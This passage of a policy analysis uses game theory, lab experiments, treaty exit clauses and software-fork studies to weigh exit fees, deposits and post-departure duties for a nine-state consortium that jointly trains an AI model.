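With *c* = 3 and *t* = 5, a member needs patience of at least 0.50 to cooperate if its exit value is 1, 0.67 if it is 2 and 0.95 if it is 2.9. A member that loses almost nothing by leaving will therefore cooperate only if it cares about the future almost as much as the present. Few governments are that patient, and doubts about the consortium's survival lower a member's patience further.

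The formula assumes that the others notice cheating at once, which is unrealistic for tampering. If they notice it with probability *q* in each period, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (*t* − *c*) / (*t* − *c* + *q*(*c* − *v*)).

At a detection rate of 30%, the required patience rises from 0.50 to 0.77 for an exit value of 1, and from 0.67 to 0.87 for an exit value of 2.

The exit value also limits how severely the consortium can restrict a member, because a member will leave if staying under the restrictions is worth less than leaving. If membership is worth 3 and exit 2.9, G would leave over any restriction that lowered its payoff by more than 0.1 per period, even if it was innocent. The consortium would then be unable to use most of its graduated sanctions without driving G out.

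### How the exit value affects joining

A higher exit value has the opposite effect on a state deciding whether to join. Suppose a state could earn 2 per period without the consortium, by buying a model or training a small one. Membership is worth 3 if its partners cooperate and 0 if they betray it and it cannot leave. With a risk of betrayal *r*, joining is worthwhile if 3(1 − *r*) ≥ 2, so the state accepts a risk of up to one third. If it could get 1 by leaving after a betrayal, the condition becomes 3(1 − *r*) + *r* ≥ 2, and it accepts a risk of up to one half.

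The table puts the two calculations together.

| Exit value | Patience needed if the others notice cheating at once | Patience needed if they notice it 30% of the time | Highest risk of betrayal at which a state joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | Any |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Any |

Raising the exit value up to 2 makes states easier to recruit but gives members less reason to stay. Raising it above 2 doesn't help recruitment further, because a state that can always recover what it would have had alone already has no reason to stay out. A leaver should therefore end up no better off than if it had never joined. A free copy of the weights could easily break this rule, since D would leave with a model that cost about nine times its own contribution.

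The columns are linked because a new member's risk of betrayal depends on the other members' patience. If a generous exit tempts more of them to cheat, that risk rises. At exit values below 2, this could cancel part of the gain in recruitment.

### Leaving one partner for another

So far the exit value has been a fixed number, but a state that leaves may find new partners, in which case its exit value depends on how they treat it. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2009) studies players who can leave a partner at any time and meet a new one. If new partners know nothing of a player's past and trust it immediately, the player can cheat, leave and cheat the next partner too. In populations where everyone follows the same strategy, cooperation therefore requires an initial period in which new partners build trust.

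With the figures used above, a short trial can be enough to prevent cheating. Suppose new partners earn 1 each per period during the trial and 3 afterwards, and every player's patience is 0.9. With a one-period trial, a new partnership is worth 2.8 per period on average, and the patience required by the formula is 0.91, so the trial is slightly too short. A two-period trial is enough, because it lowers the average to 2.62 and the required patience to 0.84.

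The trial wastes honest players' time. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara find that populations with mixed strategies can do better, because some players begin to cooperate earlier. A follow-up paper, *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, models a departing player who can carry a letter from a former partner. These letters shorten the trial even though nobody can verify their content.

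States are less anonymous than these players. If G left after a tampering dispute, every potential partner would know and could demand a long trial period, even if G was innocent. That would make leaving less valuable to G without any action by the consortium. D might also struggle to find partners, who might fear being accused next.

### Experiments with an exit option

If exit is easy, honest members may leave while cheats stay. *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* (Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons, 1984) derives this prediction for self-interested players who can escape a group's costs and benefits by leaving it, but in the paper's experiments cooperators left no more often than defectors.

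*Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hauk and Nagel, 2000) compared three rules, with 21 students under each. Each student played six partners at the same time for ten rounds, and repeated this ten times. If both players in a pair cooperated, each earned 5 points. If both cheated, each lost 1 point. A player who cheated a cooperative partner earned 7 points, and the partner lost 6. Anyone who did not play earned nothing. The table gives the share of all choices.

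| Rule | Cooperated | Cheated | Did not play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could refuse to play | 36% | 64% | – |
| A pair stopped only if both refused | 38% | 26% | 36% |
| Either player could refuse | 25% | 20% | 54% |

When either player could refuse, cheating fell by more than two thirds, but more than half of the possible games never took place. Cooperation was lower than under compulsory play, although with so few sessions the difference could be chance. When a game was called off only if both players refused, cooperation held up because a willing partner still had time to win the other over. The consortium could do something similar by giving the other members time to answer D's complaint before D leaves. A rule that let G veto D's departure would be harder to defend, because a victim could not leave.

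Players who had refused but had to play anyway cheated in 81% of games, compared with 24% for those who had wanted to play. A wish to leave still doesn't show guilt, because under the rule that required both players to refuse, those who had just been cheated refused the next game 48% of the time, and those who had cheated them refused 49%. After both had cooperated, the rate was 2%.

In Wilson and Wu's *At-Will Relationships* (2016), pairs of students worked on a joint project, and each student chose privately whether to make an effort. The project succeeded 98% of the time if both did, 50% if one did and 10% if neither did. The players saw only the result, so an honest failure could look like cheating. Each player earned an average of $1.47 a round if both made an effort and $1.15 if neither did. In most versions, either player could permanently end the partnership, after which both received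 a fixed sum for each remaining round.

The exit option made players more cooperative at the start. They made an effort in 62.6% of first rounds when they could leave and 48.5% when they could not. But many more partnerships ended when the payment for leaving exceeded $1.00. On average over rounds two to five, 94% to 98% of pairs were still active with payments of $0.75 to $0.95, compared with 74% to 79% with payments of $1.05 to $1.35. By the fifth round, players were making an effort about half the time or more at the lower payments, but only about 37% of the time at the higher ones.

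Players who stayed cooperated about as much at high exit payments as at low ones. The loss of cooperation came from partnerships that had ended, which fits the consortium's problem better than declining loyalty does. Theory predicts that selfish players will quit at once when the exit payment is $1.35, yet 53% began by making an effort. The patience formula therefore predicts the direction of the effect better than it predicts how any one member will behave.

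Nosenzo and Tufano tested exit in a game played only once. Two players each had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a joint fund. Each kept token earned its owner 3 points, and each contributed token earned both players 2 points. In one version, either player could cancel the game after seeing both contributions. Cancelling gave each player 61 points, just above the 60 each would earn if neither contributed.

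The right to cancel raised average contributions from 22% to 47% of the tokens. Contributions stayed at 22% when players could decide before the game whether to take part. The threat of departure may therefore restrain dishonest states, but voluntary membership may do little to select honest ones.

But at least one player cancelled in 76% of the pairs, usually after contributing more than the other, so most of the promised cooperation never took effect. Average earnings were about 64 points without the right to cancel and could not have exceeded 66 with it, even if every remaining pair had contributed everything.

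Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) found that low barriers to exit led to many wasteful break-ups without changing the level of cooperation. Players tended to overestimate how likely their partner was to leave, and left for that reason. A consortium member might likewise prepare its own fork because it believes another member is doing so, and its preparations could convince the rest that a split is coming.

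In Nosenzo and Tufano's laboratory game, cancelling wiped out whatever a player had gained by cheating. But if D leaves because G tampered with M2, G keeps its copy of M2 and any advantage it gained in past negotiations. Exit should therefore deter G less than it deterred the players in the game.

### Evidence from treaties and software

States have long had the right to leave many of the agreements they sign. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) notes that withdrawal clauses are pervasive, although scholars of international law had largely ignored them. *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (Opinio Juris, 2005) reports Helfer's argument that a lawful departure can sometimes help the international legal system work. Those who draft such clauses face the same difficulty as in the table above, because an exit makes an agreement easier to reach but can also encourage opportunism later.

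States have rarely left international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 488 exits since 1914 in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* Their research covers 534 organisations and 198 states, according to United Nations University's *Exit from International Organizations*, which means an average of fewer than one exit per organisation. Many exits were temporary, and states often left to obtain reforms, so some exits worked as an extreme form of complaint. At a United Nations University (2026) event, von Borzyskowski disputed the common belief that exits are becoming more frequent and that nationalism and populism are their main causes.

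Leaving has drawbacks even where a treaty sets no penalty. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that leaving an organisation damages a state's reputation and its later cooperation, because others may see it as going back on a commitment.

One departure seldom destroys an organisation. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that there is any general link between withdrawals and an organisation's death. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, argues that a single exit can strengthen an organisation, but that the danger grows when a larger share of members leave at about the same time. This supports the earlier suggestion that single members could fork under the clause but groups of three or more should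 have to negotiate.

The record on treaties is probably too reassuring for the nine states, because a country that leaves an international organisation usually loses its services and takes away nothing comparable to a trained model. Free software is a closer comparison, because its licences let anyone copy the whole product and continue developing it under another name.

*A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (Robles and González-Barahona, 2012) identified 220 significant forks by searching Wikipedia. Since 2003, only about 20 had appeared each year, and the number had not kept pace with the growth of free software. Developers can copy the code at no cost, but a fork also needs a new name, its own website and tools, and people willing to work on it. Many developers disapprove of forking because it divides the community and duplicates work.

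Most forks did not begin with a breakdown of trust. In 27% of cases, the main reason was technical, such as a feature the original developers had rejected, and in 20% the original project had stopped or seemed about to. In another 13%, developers wanted development to take more account of the community, as when contributors created LibreOffice after Oracle took over the owner of OpenOffice.org. Disagreements within the team accounted for 7%, and no category covered suspected sabotage.

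Robles and González-Barahona also found that, excluding the 44 forks that replaced a dying project, the original and the fork were both still active in 55% of cases. In 17% only the fork had ended, and in 12% only the original had. Only seven forks had merged back into the original, and even then the developers often discarded one of the two versions. The sample favours successful forks, since one that failed within weeks may never have appeared on Wikipedia.

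These results suggest that D's departure need not destroy the consortium, but that D is unlikely to return. They are less informative about cost, because a small team can maintain a copy of a program for years, whereas a fork of a large AI model falls behind unless its owner can pay for new training runs. Robles and González-Barahona also noticed that some projects had split repeatedly, and suggested that a first fork makes later ones easier to justify. If D leaves successfully, Member I may leave over a smaller grievance.

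### Inventing a dispute in order to leave

Under the draft clause, a member can leave after a 90-day lock if the others have rejected its request for a rerun. This gives a state that wants to leave with the weights a reason to invent a dispute. It could exaggerate an odd test result, or tamper with the model and then claim to have discovered the change.

The clause perversely makes it easier to leave over a weak complaint than a strong one, because the others are more likely to reject a weak complaint, and their rejection allows the complainant to leave. Suppose D pays half of the $275 million rerun, as under the charge described earlier, and the other eight pay about $17 million each. Each of the eight would lose $625 million if the model had been altered, and the rerun removes 80% of that risk, so they should agree to it if they put the chance of tampering above 3.4%. If D's evidence is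 so weak that they put the chance at 2%, they will refuse, and D may leave with checkpoint 768.

A member has reason to stage a dispute only if its fork is worth more to it than staying. Call the value of staying *S*, the value of the fork *F* and the value of leaving without one, after the others have exposed the trick, *X*. If the chance of exposure is *e*, staging pays when

(1 − *e*)*F* + *eX* > *S*.

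The chance of exposure must therefore be at least (*F* − *S*) / (*F* − *X*). With *S* = 3 and *X* = 1, deterring a member takes a 20% chance of exposure if its fork is worth 3.5 and a 33% chance if its fork is worth 4.

Planted evidence might carry that risk, because the logs and the second run could lead back to the accuser. A selective questionnaire carries much less risk, because an honest state could also run many tests and believe the one striking result. Even a panel that rejected D's complaint could therefore rarely establish bad faith. The earlier rule that members describe their tests beforehand would help, but a patient member could wait for a test that fails by chance.

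The timing of a complaint would provide some evidence of whether it is a pretext for leaving. A member that plans to leave does best to complain just after an expensive run and before the bill for the next one arrives. Suppose a quarter of all complaints are pretexts, 90% of pretexts come in the three months after a run, and honest complaints are spread evenly over the year. A complaint in those three months has a 55% chance of being a pretext. But honest members also start using the new model in those months and notice its faults. If half of all honest complaints came then, the chance would be 38%, which is far too low to justify denying anyone the right to leave.

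The rule that a leaver may not take a quarantined checkpoint also discourages members from staging a dispute, because an accuser that leaves loses the training it disputes. D's complaint puts 192 segments in doubt, worth about $0.2 billion. A dishonest member would claim that the tampering happened later. If it disputed only the last 16 segments, it would lose about $17 million of training, provided that the other members accepted the checkpoint saved before those segments.

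Wilson and Wu's experiment is the closest evidence on how players respond to such incentives. In one version, the player who ended the partnership received $1.25 a round and the other received $0.75. Most players left at the first opportunity, even though two players who both left at once could expect to earn less than two who stayed and made no effort. In another version, the player left behind received the larger payment. Fewer partnerships ended, but players who had stopped making an effort were less likely to start again.

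Cooperation was highest when an arbitrator gave the larger payment to whichever player had been more cooperative. Each of these versions had only two sessions and fewer than 30 players. The arbitrator also had an easier task than the consortium's panel, which may be unable to tell a victim of tampering from a member that faked the tampering.

The simplest way to remove the incentive is to let members leave on the same terms whether or not they allege tampering. A state that wanted the weights would not need to accuse anyone, and an innocent G would keep its reputation. Members could also take accusations more seriously, because nobody would gain a fork by accusing another member. But more members might leave if they no longer needed a dispute to do so, so the exit terms would have to discourage departures instead.

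### What tips the balance

Cooperation depends heavily on whether the members plan future training runs. Suppose D's fork is worth 3 in its first year, the same as membership, but loses 30% of its value each year because D cannot afford to train a successor. At a patience of 0.9, the fork is worth an average of 0.81 per year, so D has strong reason to stay in a consortium that keeps renewing its model. If the members plan no further runs, the joint model loses value as fast as the fork. Leaving is then worth as much as staying, the required patience rises to 1, and no realistic member is patient enough. Cooperation is therefore likely to falter near the end of a project that trains only one model.

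By the same reasoning, a large group of departing states is more dangerous than a single one, because the group can pay for new training runs that keep its fork up to date. Leaving is also worth more to a state if it can join a rival project that will accept its chips and data regardless of why it left.

Openly released models can make exit less important. If D could download a model nearly as good as the joint one, it would gain little by forking. The members would still need a reason to stay together, such as a model that works better in their own languages. If the project had a long lead over everyone else, however, a copy of the weights could be worth more than years of further membership, and an easy exit would invite defection.

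The consortium gains most from treating proven cheats differently from other leavers. Suppose a leaver keeps 2 but loses 1 of that if the panel finds it tampered. If the panel catches half of the cheats, a cheat can expect 1.5, and the patience needed for cooperation falls from 0.67 to 0.57. If the panel also wrongly condemns 5% of innocent members, an innocent member can still expect 1.95 and will join as long as the risk of betrayal is no more than 95%. If the panel catches no cheats and condemns the same 5%, the rule deters nobody and makes membership slightly riskier for honest states.

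## Notice, price and duties for a member that leaves

If the nine states let members leave with a checkpoint even if they don't allege tampering, the exit terms have to discourage members from leaving just to get the weights. The draft clause requires 90 days' notice and a secure site, but sets no price and no duties after the transfer. Treaties and joint-venture contracts offer examples of both, although most deal with property that a departing partner cannot copy.

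### Exit terms in three treaties

Article X of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, lets a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The state must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and state what those events are. The 1963 treaty restricting nuclear tests had almost the same clause (Hansard, 1963), but it required neither reasons nor notice to the Council. The drafters of the 1968 treaty added both requirements (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004). The leaving state still judges its own case, so the duty to give reasons hardly restricts it. For the consortium, a written statement would be more useful, because a panel could later compare D's stated reasons with what D did with its fork.

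Article 28 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, the 2015 climate treaty, bars a state from giving notice of withdrawal during its first three years as a party and then requires a year's notice. The article lists no duties that continue after a state leaves.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is the closest of the three to a joint training project. Its members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) bars members from giving notice of withdrawal in the first ten years, and bars Euratom, as host, from leaving at all. A departing member still owes its share of the construction cost. If it leaves while the reactor is operating, it also owes its share of the dismantling cost.

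| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Paris Agreement | ITER Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest notice | Any time | After three years | After ten years |
| Length of notice | Three months | One year | Until the end of the next financial year |
| Duties named for a leaver | None | None | Construction costs, sometimes dismantling costs, and duties on intellectual property |
| Shared property and know-how | No rule for a leaver | No rule for a leaver | No refund, but licences continue in both directions |

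A ten-year lock would be too long for an AI model. At the earlier rate of decline, 30% a year, a checkpoint would have only 3% of its value left by then. ITER's rule on construction costs is easier to adapt. To stop members leaving just before the bill for the next run arrives, the consortium could require every member to commit to that run before any member receives the current run's final checkpoint. D would then owe its $311 million even if it left the following week. It should also receive the checkpoint it had paid for, unless it preferred to give up both.

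ITER's licences could be a model for how to treat know-how. When a member leaves, it and the remaining members keep their royalty-free rights to use each other's inventions for public fusion research. Similarly, D could keep running its fork, and the other eight could keep weights trained on D's data. D could take its files back but could not demand that the others train a new model without them.

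### When one partner names the price

Joint venture agreements often contain a buy-sell clause, also called a Texas shootout. One partner names a price, and the other must either buy the first partner's share or sell its own at that price. The first partner could end up either buying or selling, which is supposed to make it name a fair price.

Suppose A and B each own half of a firm that A values at $120 million. If A names $60 million as the price of a half, it ends up with $60 million in value whether B buys or sells. But if A suspects that B values the firm less, it may name $45 million instead. B will sell if it values the firm at less than $90 million, and A then ends up with $75 million in value. If B values the firm at $100 million, it will buy. A then receives only $45 million, and the firm goes to the partner that values it less, which wastes $20 million. A should name the lower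 price if it thinks B is more likely than not to sell.

Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, identified this flaw and asked when any procedure could avoid it. They wanted the asset to go to the partner that values it most, and every partner to expect at least as much as it would get by keeping its share. They assumed that each partner knows only its own valuation and that all valuations come independently from the same distribution. Such a procedure exists as long as no partner owns too large a share. If every valuation between zero and some maximum is equally likely, the condition for *n* partners with shares *r*₁ to *r*ₙ is

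*r*₁^(*n*/(*n*−1)) + … + *r*ₙ^(*n*/(*n*−1)) ≤ *n* / (*n* + 1).

For two partners, the squares of the shares may total at most 2/3, so neither may own more than about 79%. Nine equal partners easily meet the condition, with a sum of 0.76 against a limit of 0.90. Equal shares help because a partner that doesn't know whether it will buy or sell has less reason to misstate its valuation. A partner that owns nearly everything knows it can only sell, so it has a reason to exaggerate its valuation.

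The procedure is an auction. The highest bidder gets the asset, and each partner pays its own bid minus the average of the others' bids. If three equal partners bid $60 million, $50 million and $10 million, the first pays $30 million and gets the asset, the second pays $15 million and gets nothing, and the third receives $45 million. Partners with unequal shares also make side payments before the bidding. Cramton and colleagues acknowledge that such auctions are uncommon.

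Buy-sell clauses are common in contracts, but partners seldom use them. Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?*, cite a survey of American property investment trusts in which all 33 respondents had such clauses and 82% rarely or never used them. They tested the clause on 116 students. Two partners each owned half of a business worth 150 or 400 points, which would be worth 100 more under a single owner. One partner could offer to buy, offer to sell, or name a price at which the other had to either buy or sell.

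In the low-value case, the best price under the buy-sell clause was 125 points, which left each partner with 125. But a partner that offered to sell for 145 could expect the other to accept, because the other would end up with 105 points by buying and 75 by refusing. When both partners knew the value, more than 90% of offers were simple offers to buy or sell. The share was 84% when only the partner receiving the offer knew the value, and 62% to 72% when only the partner making it did. Simple offers often failed, and 15% of pairs remained in joint ownership even when both partners knew the value. When an uninformed partner made the offer and the business was worth 400, 51% of pairs remained in joint ownership.

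Contracts also tend to leave open who must name the price. Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships*, found that leaving this open leads to unequal and inefficient outcomes when one partner knows more than the other. A consortium that wants a shotgun clause should therefore make it compulsory in a deadlock and decide beforehand who names the price.

### Why the rule suits weights badly

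In an ordinary buy-out, one partner pays the other and keeps the business. If D sold its interest in M2 to the other eight members, it could still have a copy on its servers. The buyers would be paying for exclusivity, but they would get it only if D deleted every copy, which they could not verify.

Even if they could, D would be in a poor position to name a price. If G's government knows whether its engineers altered M2, it can buy at that price when the model is sound and sell when it is not, so D would lose out either way.

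Computing power is easier to divide, because two states cannot use the same chip at the same time. But Cramton and colleagues assumed that every partner has enough money for any payment the procedure requires. If D cannot afford to buy the other eight shares of a joint data centre, the others can name a low price, knowing D will have to sell. Cramton and colleagues also studied assets that partners cannot efficiently sell to outsiders. Chips have outside buyers, so the founding agreement could instead give D a ninth of the market price or let it remove a ninth of the chips.

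### How high an exit fee can be

Since a departing member can keep the weights, the consortium may want to charge a fee for leaving. *Making exit costly but efficient* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2019) derives such a fee for a federation of two members. A member deciding whether to leave normally ignores the other's losses, so the fee should equal the benefit that the remaining member loses plus that member's one-off separation costs. A member will then leave only if it gains more than the other loses.

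The fee also has an upper limit, because a member can leave by force. Let *H* be the harm to those who remain, *f* the cost to the leaver of a forceful exit and *k* its own one-off costs in a lawful one. The best fee is the smaller of

*H* and *f* − *k*.

For the nine states, leaving by force means taking M2 and ignoring the exit clause. Suppose that D's departure would cost the others $330 million, of which $311 million is D's share of the next run and the rest pays for new keys and contracts. If D left by force, it would lose $250 million from damage to its reputation and the end of all cooperation. If it left lawfully, it would spend $50 million on a secure site, so the exit fee can be at most the $200 million difference. If the consortium charged the full $330 million, D would do better to take M2 and pay nothing.

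Huysmans and Crombez suggest a fixed fee at this upper limit if members cannot observe one another's gains and losses. No federal constitution allows a member to leave by paying a penalty, so they could not test their formula against real cases. They found two federations where other exit conditions mattered. Montenegro left its union with Serbia peacefully in 2006, soon after a three-year waiting period ended. Nevis is still in a federation with Saint Kitts because only 62% of voters supported leaving in 1998 and the constitution required two thirds. The right to leave may also give politicians on Saint Kitts a reason to consider Nevis's interests.

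Montenegro's quick departure suggests that a waiting period may delay an exit without changing anyone's mind. Neither case involved a member that could take a copy of the federation's main asset.

### One fee for two different leavers

The formula doesn't depend on why a member wants to leave. Suppose D is the victim of tampering. By the earlier figures, a fork from checkpoint 768 reduces D's expected cost from $1.00 billion to $0.48 billion. If D also gives up $400 million in benefits from future joint models, it gains $120 million by leaving. Member E has no grievance, but it gains $180 million by taking its chips and its copy of the weights to a rival project that wants them. The other members don't know either figure, and they don't know which state is telling the truth.

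| Exit fee | Result for D, the victim | Result for E, the opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Leaves with a gain of $20 million | Leaves with a gain of $80 million |
| $150 million | Has to stay | Leaves with a gain of $30 million |
| $200 million | Has to stay | Stays |

The fee has to be at least $180 million to deter E, but D can leave only if the fee is below $120 million. A compromise of $150 million is the worst choice, because D, the victim, would have to stay while E, the opportunist, could still leave.

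A single fee could work if victims always gained more from leaving than opportunists did. If D gained $180 million and E gained $120 million, for example, any fee between those amounts would deter E and still let D leave. The consortium can't count on this, because E can choose the most profitable moment to leave and arrange new partners in advance, whereas D leaves because of a dispute it didn't plan.

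A departing member's fee should go to somebody outside the consortium, such as the body that inspects forks. Without a fee, the other eight members would rather pay $275 million for a rerun than lose D's $311 million contribution. If they received more than $36 million from D when it left, they would do better to refuse the rerun and let D go. They might even treat a member badly to collect its fee. Paying the fee to an outsider instead would not change D's incentive to stay or leave.

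### Delayed release and refundable deposits

If a delay costs E more than D, the consortium can combine it with a fee that deters E but still lets D leave. Suppose E's fork is worth $600 million on the day of transfer. If the consortium withholds the checkpoint for an extra six months, the fork loses about 16% of its value, or $98 million, and E's gain from leaving falls to $82 million. D wants a trustworthy model for legal work more than the newest one, and it can use an older model in the meantime. If the delay costs D $30 million, its gain falls to $90 million. A fee of $85 million would then exceed E's gain but not D's.

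That margin is small. If D had to negotiate over the sea boundary during those six months, the delay might cost it $60 million, and no fee would work. A delay also doesn't affect M2 or any other checkpoint a member already runs on its own servers.

A refundable deposit can work without the delay if a panel has some ability to tell a victim from an opportunist. Each member pays a deposit to an outside custodian, and after a member leaves, the panel decides whether to return it. Suppose a victim would lose its deposit 40% of the time and an opportunist 90% of the time. With a deposit of $240 million, D, the victim, expects to lose $96 million, less than its $120 million gain. E, the opportunist, expects to lose $216 million, more than its $180 million gain. Any deposit between $200 million and $300 million would have this effect.

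The panel must do better than guessing, but it doesn't have to be very accurate. With these gains, a victim's chance of losing the deposit must be at most two thirds of an opportunist's. For example, no deposit would work if the victim's chance were 60% and the opportunist's were 75%.

The consortium has to charge a fee on the day a member leaves, when it knows least about the member's motives, but it can hold a deposit for two years and watch what the member does. If E gives its fork to a rival project within months, that is much better evidence of its intentions than anything the panel could have learned from the original complaint. It isn't conclusive, because a victim of tampering may also look for new partners. The panel should therefore compare the leaver's conduct with the reasons in its notice.

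The custodian should collect the deposit before any dispute, for instance at $60 million a year for four years. A member that leaves by force with M2 then loses the whole deposit, so it has no incentive to leave that way to avoid paying. However, nine deposits would tie up $2.16 billion, almost twice the cost of the current training run, and poorer states might not join. The custodian could pay interest and accept government bonds instead of cash, but D would still have to trust a panel that wrongly keeps a victim's deposit two times in five.

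### Duties after departure

The ITER Agreement shows why the founding agreement should list the duties that continue after a member leaves. ITER members may use the technology they receive only for peaceful purposes and may not pass it on to anyone for non-peaceful use. The agreement keeps France bound by these rules when it takes over the reactor for dismantling. For a member that withdraws, it provides only that withdrawal does not affect continuing obligations, so a former member could argue that the rules on peaceful use bind only current members.

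The nine states could avoid that argument by adding these paragraphs to their draft clause:

8. After leaving, the former member protects its copy, and every model it makes from that copy, at the level of security that the inspector approved. It admits inspectors at least once a year.
9. It does not give or sell the copy, or any model made from it, to anyone else.
10. The former member and the consortium tell each other about any sign of tampering they find in the checkpoint or in the training that produced it.
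11. Both preserve the evidence from any unresolved dispute and answer the panel's questions about it.
12. The duties in paragraphs 8 and 9 end after five years, or earlier if an inspector finds that openly released models are as capable as the checkpoint.

The tenth paragraph protects D as much as it protects the other members. If the auditors discovered a year later that somebody had altered checkpoint 512, D's fork would have the same fault, and D would have no other way to find out. The twelfth paragraph prevents D from having to guard an obsolete model forever.

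### Enforcement against a sovereign state

Once D has the weights, nobody can force it to keep these promises. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and never complied with it. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006, according to doc.surf's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The treaty requires inspections only of its member states, and its exit clause does not require a state that leaves to return material or equipment.

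International courts may not be available either. Under the ITER agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, members that cannot settle a dispute may ask for a mediator, who must hold a meeting within 30 days and finish within another 60. The mediator can only recommend a solution, and the dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. The nine states could accept compulsory arbitration in advance, but D might ignore a ruling against it.

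They can enforce some duties through assets that D does not control. Suppose that D could sell its fork for $100 million and that inspectors would detect the sale half the time. The custodian would have to hold at least $200 million of D's deposit to make the sale unprofitable. If the fork's price falls by 30% a year, $140 million is enough in the second year and $98 million in the third. The custodian could therefore return $100 million of D's $240 million deposit after the first year and another $42 million after the second. If it returned the money faster, the remaining deposit would be too small to make a sale unprofitable.

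The consortium can also put duties on the members that stay. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can monitor the material. The remaining eight could likewise agree not to sell chips or technical support to a former member that refuses inspection. The ban would hurt D only if D needed what they sell, and a member that traded heavily with D might break the ban.

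Inspectors are more likely to detect a public sale or a large new data centre than a copy on a hidden hard drive. If the chance of detecting a sale were 10% instead of 50%, the deposit needed to prevent a $100 million sale would be $1 billion, more than three times D's share of the next training run. Few states would pay that much to join. If secretly using or selling a model could be worth billions, the consortium would have to keep members from holding usable copies of it.
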